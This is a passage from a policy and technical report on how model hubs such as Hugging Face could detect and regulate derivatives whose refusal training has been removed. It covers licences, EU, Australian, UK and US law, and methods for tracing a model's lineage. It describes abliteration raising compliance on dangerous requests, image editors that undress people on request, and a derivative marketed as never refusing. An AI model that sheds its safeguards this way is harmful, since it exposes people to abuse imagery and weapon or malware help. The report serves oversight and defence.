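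A year later, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), from the non-profit AI Forensics, examined the problem more systematically. It covered Spaces, the Hugging Face demos that let visitors run a model in the browser. On 25 June the researchers collected the most-liked demos for 14 tasks, up to 100 for each. They then used a language model to search the source code of those that produced images or video for any check on what users asked for or received. Only 3% of the audited demos checked their output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture.

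The researchers then tested nine models behind popular image-editing demos. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it once, in plain words, to make the person topless. Seven of the nine complied.

To find out what visitors wanted, the researchers also put up image-editing demos that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions, and 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% (about 61% of all submissions) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture. The researchers used another model to classify the requests and checked a sample by hand. They could not tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. About 50 of the requests concerned minors.

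The audit concerns demos and image models, so it is only indirect evidence about weakened text models. Image generators often rely on a separate filter instead of trained refusals, and the original model may already comply with the same requests as its derivative. Bouchaud and Semenzin did not compare the seven compliant models with their base models, and a comparison might have found no regression. Their code review could also have missed filters outside the demos' own code, although the second test suggests that any such filters had little effect.

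The results are more relevant to Hugging Face's role as an inference host, where it could filter requests even to models that never learned to refuse. A regression test at upload would not replace that filtering.

### Terms that follow a model

The base model's developer can also set rules for derivatives through the model's licence. Open-weight licences usually allow people to modify and share the model, but some forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares it to pass on the same restrictions.

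Hugging Face was an early supporter of one such family, the OpenRAIL licences. The share of its model repositories using them rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% at the end of January 2023, according to figures cited by Gorwa and Veale. Other developers wrote their own terms. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, forbids users to break Chinese law, and the one for Falcon 180B, from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "minors and/or living beings in any way".

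Each release keeps the licence it came with, so terms from 2022 or 2024 still matter for the many derivatives of older models. The main conditions in five common licences are these:

| Licence | Limits on use | What the maker of a derivative must pass on | Naming and notices | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | Meta's acceptable use policy | The licence and an attribution notice | Name must begin with "Llama"; maker must display "Built with Llama" | Meta may end it for any breach, and the user must then delete the model |
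| Gemma terms (2024) | Google's prohibited use policy | The terms, with the use limits as an enforceable condition | Notices on modified files | Google may end it for a breach |
| OpenRAIL-M (2022) | A list of forbidden uses in the licence | The licence, with the use limits as an enforceable condition | Notices on modified files | Forbidden use ends the permission, in the version Gorwa and Veale describe |
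| Apache 2.0 | None | The licence and existing notices | Notices on modified files; no general right to the developer's trademarks | Patent rights end if the user brings certain patent claims |
| MIT | None | The copyright and permission notice | No naming rule | No termination clause |

Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Google's policy for Gemma forbids attempts to get around safety filters. OpenRAIL-M restricts uses such as exploiting minors or spreading falsehoods to harm others, but has no comparable ban on making a model more willing to comply with requests.

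Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so its use restrictions no longer apply to derivatives of its latest open models. Many Qwen and Mistral models also use Apache 2.0. A hub that relied on licences to justify removing derivatives with weakened safety training could not use that justification for derivatives of these models.

### The same change under two licences

Suppose a developer abliterates Llama-3.2-1B and posts the result as "FreeChat-1B" under an MIT licence. The developer has broken the naming rule and left out Meta's licence and notices. The developer could easily correct these faults by renaming the model "Llama-FreeChat-1B", restoring the documents and adding "Built with Llama". The model would still breach Meta's policy because the developer intentionally removed its safety measures. Meta could end the developer's permission and demand the model's removal.

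Suppose the developer does the same to GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released under the MIT licence, according to Goodtech's *Mystère Ox Alpha résolu* (2026). The developer may call it "FreeChat", sell access to it and advertise that it never refuses, as long as the copyright and permission notice stays with the files. No term in the licence lets Z.ai object to the loss of refusals. If Hugging Face wanted to remove the model, it would have to rely on its content policy or general discretion.

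The licence therefore decides the outcome in these two cases, regardless of danger. It could give a hub grounds to remove a small, fairly weak Llama derivative but not a far more capable model with the same regression. Nor can a hub infer the terms from a model family's name. GLM-5.3 itself has a licence other than MIT, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes, and Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* lists a licence of the same name. Any screening system would have to look up the terms for the exact base model.

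The ban on intentional removal would not apply if the developer had weakened Llama-3.2-1B's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it on medical questions. Meta's policy also prohibits failing to tell users about "known dangers" of a system, but an accidental loss is not a known danger until somebody measures it. If a hub tested the model and sent the developer the result, failing to tell users could then be a breach.

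### Who can enforce a licence

A licence is enforceable primarily by whoever granted it. Meta can act against someone who breaks the Llama terms, but a member of the public harmed by a Llama derivative generally can't sue under the licence because they aren't a party to it. Meta may also decide that pursuing a hobbyist isn't worth the trouble.

Even the developer's legal position is uncertain. Copyright protects human authorship, and it is unsettled whether it covers weights computed by a training program. If it does not, the developer must rely mainly on contract, which binds people who agreed to it. Hugging Face lets a developer require users to click to accept a licence before downloading. Gorwa and Veale note that courts generally treat this kind of agreement as stronger than terms a visitor is assumed to have accepted. But somebody who downloads a compressed copy from a third party may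 never have clicked to accept Meta's licence.

A developer who claims copyright can ask Hugging Face to take a model down. If the uploader sends a valid objection, the developer has 14 US business days to start legal action, according to ConductAtlas. An uploader may find it hard to fight a large company in court, but a company that sues would risk a ruling that its weights have no copyright protection.

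Hugging Face can also enforce licences itself. Its terms of service forbid users from removing a model's licence notice, and its 2023 content policy restricted anything that violates "an applicable License". It could therefore remove the hypothetical Llama derivative without waiting for Meta or judging how dangerous the model was.

Hugging Face has used this power in a way that shows the risks. In 2023 it removed a model that appeared to let users make Xi Jinping, China's leader, sing whatever they wanted. Staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of the voice-conversion software used to build the model. Hugging Face published a partly redacted takedown request, so Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether it came from the software's developers, a government or someone else. In 2021 GitHub had received demands under Chinese law to remove similar programs, and many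 of those programs remained accessible from Europe.

The voice model may well have broken its licence, but much of what it could produce would count as ordinary satire in many countries. By enforcing the licence, Hugging Face turned an obscure developer's ban on politics into a platform rule. The company accepts any licence users attach, and many contain terms as vague as "political" or "harm". If it enforced them all, its moderators would have to interpret thousands of privately written licences. It could reduce that problem by enforcing only specific terms, such as Meta's ban on removing safety measures, but it would then need to explain why it had chosen those.

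### How often the terms disappear

Licence terms can restrain a derivative only if they carry over from one copy to the next. Use limits are supposed to carry over this way, but often they do not. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of model family trees, found that licences tend to drift from restrictive to permissive as people build derivatives from derivatives, often in violation of the original terms.

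Licence terms are also lost when programmers put models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a programmer put a model into an application, the restrictive clauses disappeared because the programmer had released the application under permissive terms. This figure is not the rate for models with weakened safety training, and it may overstate real breaches, because a programmer can sometimes license the application's own code permissively while the model remains under its original terms.

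Much of this is probably carelessness. Hugging Face lets uploaders fill in the licence field themselves, and someone uploading a compressed model may choose "MIT" without reading Meta's conditions. Meta's terms still apply, but the wrong label hides them from the next user, who may build a product believing there are no limits.

A hub could easily catch many licensing mistakes by comparing a derivative's stated licence with that of its base. It would not need to run the model, and it could ask the uploader to correct the entry before publication. However, the comparison would not detect lost safety training. A Llama derivative with weakened refusals would pass if it had the right name and documents, as would any properly labelled derivative of an MIT-licensed model. The comparison would also fail if the uploader named the wrong base or none at all.

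## What the law asks of hubs

No licence requires a hub to look for lost safety training. None of the main laws on platforms or AI in the European Union, Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States requires a hub to test whether a derivative refuses less than its base model. These laws do require hubs to act on certain kinds of illegal content, and they differ in how they treat a hub that looks for problems on its own initiative.

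| | Must a hub test refusals before distribution? | Must it act on notice? | Does knowing more create legal risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Yes, for illegal content | Only if the hub learns of something illegal and leaves it up |
| Australia | No | Yes, including for some misused models | Yes, because the hub must enforce its terms once it knows of a breach |
| UK | No, but it must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Yes, for illegal content | Only if the hub learns of something illegal and leaves it up |
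| US | No | Yes, for intimate images and child abuse material | Little in civil law, more in federal criminal law |

### Illegal content and lawful models

Platform law mainly concerns illegal content, such as sexual images of children or pirated films. A text model without refusals is usually lawful to publish. It may explain how to make a weapon if asked, but the hub stores only the weights, and any harm depends on what users do with them.

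Gorwa and Veale point out that models sometimes memorise and reproduce their training material, so a model can in a sense contain illegal content as well as being a tool. They concluded that hubs operated in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" between platform law and AI law. That is less true now that Australia regulates hubs by name and the EU has banned one class of AI system.

Suppose a hobbyist abliterates Qwen2.5-7B and posts the result on Hugging Face. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, abliteration raised the model's compliance on biology from 43% to 99%. The model card describes the change accurately, and the page contains no illegal text or pictures. The derivative's legal position varies by jurisdiction.

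### Hosting rules in the European Union

The Digital Services Act is the EU's general law on online intermediaries. Under Article 6, a company that stores files for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it removes the content or blocks access promptly after finding out. Article 16 requires these companies to give people a way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination.

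Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with relevant expertise that national regulators have approved. There are more than 70, including the Bank of Ireland for financial scams and Child Focus for child abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback draft trusted flaggers guidelines under Digital Services Act*. The platform must still verify that the content is illegal. Even a trusted flagger could not oblige Hugging Face to remove the Qwen derivative just by reporting its 99% compliance rate, because EU law does not require a model to refuse.

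Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to search for signs of illegal activity. An order to examine every upload for illegal content would almost certainly break this rule. An order to measure refusals is harder to classify, because a safety regression is not illegal content. Even if Article 8 bars such an order, EU lawmakers could create the duty in a new law.

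Hubs can still choose to screen models. Article 7 lets a host keep its liability exemption when it investigates in good faith and with due care, so testing derivatives would not in itself make Hugging Face liable for them. But the hub would have to act on anything illegal it found, which in some cases could include the model itself. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed primarily for hacking, if the distributor intends that use. A prosecutor might try to apply this rule to the makers of the GLM-5.3 derivative, who told users they had tested it by generating ransomware. The rule would be a poor fit for the Qwen derivative.

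The Digital Services Act has stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, which could plausibly include the spread of models that have lost their safety training. Hugging Face has about 18 million users worldwide, so it is probably below the threshold, although the law also counts visitors without accounts.

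### The AI Act and people who modify models

The EU's AI Act applies to people and companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main duties fall on the "provider", broadly whoever develops a model and supplies it under their own name. Alibaba, for example, is the provider of Qwen. A hub does not become a provider merely by storing someone else's upload.

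The hobbyist probably isn't a provider either. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises the Commission's view that someone who significantly modifies a model may become a provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For a given model size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a modifier would need to train on about 6 trillion to reach the threshold. Somebody who fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens uses about 1/600,000 of that amount, and abliteration takes even less compute.

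This threshold measures how much work went into a modification, which is almost unrelated to how much safety training the model lost. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission's AI Office bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

CADE notes that the Act exempts even providers from some duties when they release a model under a free licence, earn no money from it and publish its weights and architecture. This exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act requires the developers of these models, not the hubs, to assess and reduce the risks, and developers could reasonably consider how easily other people can remove the refusals.

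### The ban on nudification systems

A newer EU rule is more relevant to hubs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines for breaking the Act's prohibitions can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

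The ban clearly covers anyone who supplies a system intended for these purposes. It also covers a supplier whose system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, list refusal training as one possible safeguard. Someone who removes the refusals from an image editor and releases a version that readily undresses people may therefore break the ban, unless they add another effective safeguard. An open-source licence is no defence, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*.

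The original developer's position depends on what counts as a "significant" modification, a term the regulation does not define. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures probably qualifies, but running a ready-made tool with one command might not. If it does not, developers of open image models would need safeguards that withstand such tools.

Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that careful open-source providers should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly adopts this position. It requires safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system, and when people get around them, what the provider must do to correct the problem depends partly on how it released the system. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the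 Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

The ban probably does not directly reach a hub that only stores weights. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model is only one component of a system and needs others, such as a user interface. The ban covers using a system, placing it on the market, or putting it into service. The Act defines placing on the market as supplying a system in the EU for the first time, which describes the uploader better than the hub.

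A hub might still have to act on reports of illegal content. If an uploader posts a complete nudification system, with the model, the interface and the code to run them, it probably counts as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Hugging Face could then lose its exemption from liability if it leaves the system up after a well-founded report.

Hugging Face's Spaces are closer to what the ban describes because they combine a model with an interface. Bouchaud and Semenzin found some that were built specifically to undress people in photographs and ran on Hugging Face's infrastructure. The creator is the most obvious provider of such a system, but Hugging Face could not easily argue that it was only storing weights.

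Enforcement may be uneven at first. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The ban does not affect the Qwen derivative, which produces only text.

### Australia's rules for model distribution platforms

Australia has the most specific rules for hubs. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that makes machine learning models available as one of its purposes and lets users upload them. The standard took effect in December 2024. Its duties most relevant to models concern child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material, which includes instructions for carrying out a terrorist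 act.

A hub's terms must require uploaders to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use a model to generate such material. If the hub learns that an uploader has broken this term, it must enforce the term appropriately and, in legal proceedings, produce evidence that it did. If it learns that an account holder or an Australian user has used a model to generate the material, it must take appropriate action, such as limiting access to the model. It also needs systems that effectively deter and disrupt such use of its service.

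These rules led to the "appropriate steps" clause in Hugging Face's content policy. eSafety raised concerns with the company after Australians downloaded models from hubs and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms, and eSafety reports that the clause covers all account holders. If the company fails to act on breaches, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

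The standard does not require hubs to test models. Other services that let people generate high-impact material with AI must regularly test their models for the risk of producing child exploitation or pro-terror material, then make changes to reduce that risk. The standard excludes hubs from this category even when they let visitors run the models they host. Hugging Face therefore has no explicit duty to test the models behind its Spaces, although a visitor to a Space can get the same output as a customer of a service that must test.

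eSafety could perhaps argue that the duty to deter and disrupt misuse requires some testing. That duty extends to technology where "appropriate", which depends partly on the level of risk and the size of the service. But the examples in the standard are tools that scan for known abuse images or detect suspicious words and behaviour, which is a long way from comparing a derivative with its base.

eSafety interprets its powers broadly, as its correspondence with GitHub in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) shows. In May 2025 GitHub argued that it was not a model distribution platform, because it blocked ordinary files larger than 100 MiB and its separate service for large files was not widely used. eSafety replied in June that distributing models need only be one purpose of a service, and that users could upload a large model in several files. It also counted code for using models hosted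 elsewhere, so on its reading the rules could even cover Heretic. GitHub then objected that users could not add models to its marketplace.

eSafety also raised the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people had used to create child abuse images. GitHub might have removed the original, eSafety wrote, but "the same or substantially the same model" was still available. A hub that learns about misuse of one model may therefore have to deal with its copies too. GitHub objected that it could not detect misuse of models it did not run, a difficulty shared by any hub that only distributes files.

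The Qwen derivative raises more serious legal problems in Australia than in the EU. Under Hugging Face's terms, its maker must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk of the model giving instructions for terrorism. Removing the refusals that helped to prevent this looks like a breach. The maker could reply that the base model already complied with many dangerous requests, so the change added little risk.

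If Hugging Face tested the derivative with questions about terrorist attacks, it might find evidence of a breach and then have a duty to respond. A hub that never tests has fewer breaches to deal with, which gives it some reason not to test, but the duty to deter misuse makes deliberate ignorance risky.

Australia requires much less of hubs when the material is less extreme. eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) covers subjects such as pornography and self-harm. It requires hubs to tell customers to follow Australian content law, take proportionate action against those who don't, and give people a way to complain. The code does not require hubs to carry out a risk assessment.

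### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where users can encounter what other users upload. Its definition of content includes "data of any description", so it probably covers model files. A hub covered by the Act must assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it.

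Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice that recommend ways of meeting these duties. *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* explains that a company complies if it follows all the relevant measures in a code, but may use other methods if it can show that they work as well. The first codes on illegal content came into force in March 2025.

The UK requires more prevention than the EU does, but the duty is still limited to illegal content. The Qwen derivative would count as illegal content only if its presence on the hub, or someone's possession or use of it, amounted to one of the offences the Act covers. Answering questions about dangerous pathogens is not enough. Hugging Face would learn more about the danger by measuring the model's 56-point safety regression, but the result would not make the file illegal.

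The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, proposed a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images. This wording would cover an adapter trained for that purpose, but not a general image generator that somebody could misuse. As with Hugging Face's own rules on purpose, a hub would usually learn more from the training data and the uploader's description than from a refusal test.

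### The United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It defeats most civil claims over users' posts, generally even when the service left the post up after a complaint. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A hub could therefore test derivatives, remove some and leave others up without much additional civil liability.

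It is uncertain how Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, applies to AI models. The weights of the Qwen derivative are information that a user provided, so Hugging Face has a strong defence against a claim that it should not have published them. A victim of an attack might instead argue that the hub supplied a defective product. Some courts have allowed claims about the design of a platform's own features, but a derivative's design is mostly its maker's work.

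Section 230 protects a hub less when the hub runs the model, because the law does not cover information a company helped to create. If the Qwen derivative gave a visitor dangerous instructions through Hugging Face's own service, a court could find that Hugging Face had helped to create them. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content.

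Section 230 also has no effect on federal criminal law. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they have no general duty to search for it.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement covers images, not the models that produce them, so if Hugging Face counts as such a platform, it would have to delete a reported sample image from a model's page but could leave the model up.

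Three proposals in Congress would go much further on the most advanced models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None was law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced one. They focus on frontier AI, so hubs are not an obvious target. Approval before release would also be hard to apply to derivatives. Regulators might approve an open model with its refusals intact, and a hobbyist could post an abliterated copy the next day. A hub would have to block that copy only if the law covered derivatives and the companies that distribute them.

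Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hugging Face is not one of the six, but Nvidia is, so the hub will belong to a signatory if the sale goes through. An auditor might then ask how the hub handles weakened models, but the commitments Reuters described concern the companies' internal controls and do not include a promise to screen users' uploads.

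### Legal limits on testing for child abuse material

A hub that screened derivatives would face a serious obstacle with child sexual abuse material. The obvious test is to prompt an image model for it, but if the model generates it, the tester has created an illegal image. In the UK, making an indecent image of a child is a crime even if the image is computer-generated. US federal law also covers realistic computer-generated images and has no general exemption for safety testing.

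The recitals of the EU regulation containing the nudification ban permit testing whether a system complies with the ban, provided that national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people with a legitimate reason for handling such material. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and criminal in another. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. Before relying on an authorisation, a hub would need to check that it covered the hub's staff.

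Text models raise the same problem in some countries. The definition of child sexual exploitation material in eSafety's standard includes written descriptions, so a successful test of a text model could produce such material. Uploaders who have to minimise the risk of a model producing it may have no lawful way to measure that risk directly.

A tester can reduce the legal risk, though perhaps not eliminate it, by stopping the model after its first few words, which often reveal whether it is going to refuse. The tester could also test refusals on other subjects and assume that the result carries over, but that assumption would fail for the start-up Abliteration's models, which lost their refusals on cyberattacks but not on child sexual abuse.

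## Identifying the base model and comparing the weights

To test an upload for safety regressions, a hub would first need to know which model to compare it with. This is usually the ancestor whose developer did the safety training, which may be several steps back. The uploader may name a base model, or the hub can infer one from the upload's weights or answers. The hub can then look for signs of lost safety training by subtracting the base's weights from the upload's, or by comparing the two models' internal activations, without asking either model for a harmful answer.

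### Declared base models

According to Hugging Face's documentation, uploaders can list several models in the base field for a merge, and the site infers the relationship type if they do not specify it. Some software adds information to the model card automatically.

Uploaders usually leave the base field empty. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the hub in March 2026 and found usable base-model information in only 25.8%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Nearly all the blanks are probably omissions, since only original models have no base to declare and Lan and colleagues put fine-tuned models at 99.6% of all models on the hub. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that about a third of models have no card at all.

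Popular models are more likely to have a declared base model. Lan and colleagues found that 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth lacked one, compared with more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile. A hub that screened only its popular models would still have no declared base for over half of them.

The entries that do exist contain errors. Uploaders often copy a card from another repository without updating the base model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filtered out entries that listed the parent as a generic model name, a folder on the developer's computer, or the model itself. A hub could catch many of these mistakes at upload by accepting only the address of an existing model other than the one being uploaded.

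Even a truthful entry can lead to the wrong comparison. A fine-tuned or compressed copy of an abliterated model may show little or no regression from its immediate parent, so the hub has to trace the model back to the original developer's release. It also has to choose the right release. Meta, for example, publishes both a pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained Instruct version, and an uploader who names the first instead of the second can unintentionally hide a large regression.

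### Testing descent from the weights

Models trained separately start from different random weights, and traces of that starting point survive a great deal of training. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) based a statistical test on these traces in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of processing elements called hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, but ordinary fine-tuning does not change it. If one model descends from another, the 500th unit in the first should resemble the 500th unit in the second more than it resembles any other unit there.

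The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. The pairing is random between independent models, so the researchers can calculate a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were unrelated.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which gave 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2. To check for false matches, the researchers trained two models with the same data and architecture but different random starting weights, and the test did not identify them as related.

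This is strong evidence that a hub can detect descent when nobody has tried to disguise it. However, the test shows only that two models are related. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2 are related to each other as well as to Llama 2, so a match does not identify the parent. Zhu and colleagues also developed a version for models of different sizes and used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Although those two models are related, a hub should compare a derivative of Llama 3.2-3B with Llama 3.2-3B itself.

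*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) describes a method that uses properties of the weights to estimate which of two related models is the parent, then assembles the estimates into a family tree. A hub can also use upload dates, since a parent normally appears before its children.

A hub with millions of models cannot run a detailed test on every pair. Lan and colleagues developed a faster search, though their aim was to save storage by keeping only the differences between similar models. Their system reduces each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) to an 8-kilobyte fingerprint. It compares two fingerprints to estimate the share of bits that differ between the tensors, which is near zero for close relatives and about half for unrelated tensors. The fingerprints for 2,890 models took up about 6 gigabytes, compared with 40 terabytes for the models themselves. An index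 finds the nearest fingerprints without checking them all.

The same system computes an exact hash of every tensor. About 23% of the 961,509 tensors in the sample were identical to others. The hashes could be particularly useful for finding the base of an abliterated model, because standard abliteration edits only some of a model's matrices. The rest should remain identical to the base's unless the maker also converts them to another format.

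The nearest match is not always the parent, though. When Lan and colleagues picked four tensors at random from one Qwen model, the best match for each came from a different model. They measured storage savings and did not test how often the system would name the right parent. A hub could reasonably use such fingerprints to shortlist a few models and then apply a test like Zhu and colleagues' to them.

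### Testing descent from the outputs

An outside auditor checking an inference host may be able to send requests to a model but not download it. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. They give the suspected parent and child the same short, random prompts and count how often both predict the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure how often the child agrees with a set of control models. They conclude that the child descends from the suspected parent only if it agrees with that model significantly more often than with any control.

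On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the real relationships (its recall). These results required 3,000 prompts per model, although choosing the prompts more carefully reduced the number to 500.

Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also detected weaker similarities, including some between models that had only learned from similar data. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random from the more varied collection, precision dropped below 10%. The controls for a medical model need to include other medical models, or ordinary medical knowledge can look like evidence that two models are related. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters (individual weights), so the figures may not hold for the much larger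 models that matter most for misuse.

Zhu and colleagues give another reason to compare weights rather than outputs if the weights are available. When they compared models' predictions directly, without controls, CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, its base, than some independently trained models did. A different output test, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), gives exact statistical results, but it takes a lot of computation and requires information about the original model's training data, which many developers keep private.

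Most of these methods look for one parent. The procedure in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead returns a list of likely ancestors. It finds the candidate most similar to the upload and tests whether the two are closer than chance would explain. If they are, it adds that candidate to the list and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate passes.

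When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 entries. A hub can check each ancestor on a list this short and pick the one with the relevant safety training. The study covered models of up to 3 billion parameters and drew its test cases from chains of derivatives, so it is less informative about merges.

### Merges, quantised copies and adapters

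The right comparison for a merge depends on which models were merged. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge. That was sensible for counting family relationships, but a safety check that did the same could give the wrong result, because the less downloaded parent may be the one with weakened refusals.

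A common ancestor is often a better choice. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base W, producing W + D₁ and W + D₂, and a third averages the results. The merge differs from the base by ½(D₁ + D₂). If D₁ is an abliteration and D₂ is harmless medical training, the merge contains half of the abliteration. This calculation does not show whether that is enough to stop the merged model from refusing.

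Weight tests can often show which models a merged model is related to. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint computed from mathematical properties of the weight matrices, which linked the merged model EvoLLM-jp-7B to its source models. If the source models descend from different base models, there is no single right base, and a hub might have to compare the merged model with each of them.

Quantised copies are harder to compare directly because rounding changes nearly every weight. If the original weight is 0.137 and the quantised file stores it as 0.125, subtraction gives a difference of −0.012 that comes only from rounding. A hub could quantise the base in the same way before comparing the two, but it would need to know the format and settings the uploader used. It could also run both models on the same text and compare their internal activations.

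A model's internal calculations produce numbers called activations. Comparing activations avoids having to match individual weights, but it can make unrelated models look related. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured the similarity of seven unrelated models. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier method treated only scores below 0.5 as a sign that models were unrelated. With that method, even after correcting for statistical bias, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 against its own Instruct version. The researchers think that models trained on similar text probably learn to represent it in similar ways.

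Tang and colleagues instead measure how a model's activations change from each layer to the next, and use the pattern as a fingerprint. In their experiments, it distinguished related models from unrelated ones even after fine-tuning, quantisation or merging, and took up less than 0.3 megabytes. The hub has to run the uploaded model to obtain the fingerprint, which takes more compute than reading a file, but this may be worth doing for the quantised copies that make up most weakened repositories.

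For an adapter, the hub does not need to subtract weights, because the file already contains the difference, but it has no complete weights from which to identify the base. The dimensions of the adapter's matrices rule out models of the wrong size, but they do not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or from any full fine-tune of either. The hub therefore depends more on the uploader's declaration for adapters than for other derivatives. An uploader who wants people to use an adapter has a good reason to name the base correctly, because the adapter may work badly with any other model.

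### What the weight difference shows

Once a hub has the base model, it can compute the weight difference, ΔW, for each matrix. In a large model, these differences contain billions of numbers in total, so the hub needs a way to summarise them.

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks this operation into simpler parts. Each part measures how strongly one pattern appears in the input, multiplies that strength by a fixed number, and produces an output pattern with the resulting strength. The patterns are called singular vectors and the multipliers singular values. The parts of ΔW with the largest singular values can change the model's calculations most.

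A tiny adapter shows how this works. Let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 0). Multiplying them gives a ΔW with two rows:

- first row: (1 × 3, 1 × 0) = (3, 0)
- second row: (2 × 3, 2 × 0) = (6, 0)

This matrix has only one nonzero singular value, which equals the length of B times the length of A: √5 × 3, or about 6.7. The input (1, 0) produces an extra output of (3, 6), whose length is also about 6.7. The input (0, 1) produces no extra output. The adapter therefore responds only to the first number in the input, and whatever it adds points in the direction (1, 2). A real adapter of rank 16 can have up to 16 nonzero singular values in each matrix it changes, each with its own input and output directions.

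The decomposition shows where the change lies and how large it is, but not whether it is harmful. If this ΔW removed a model's refusals, subtracting it from the base instead of adding it might make the model refuse more, yet the singular values would be the same. Size is also a poor guide to harm, because training a model to write in a new language may change its weights far more than removing its refusals does.

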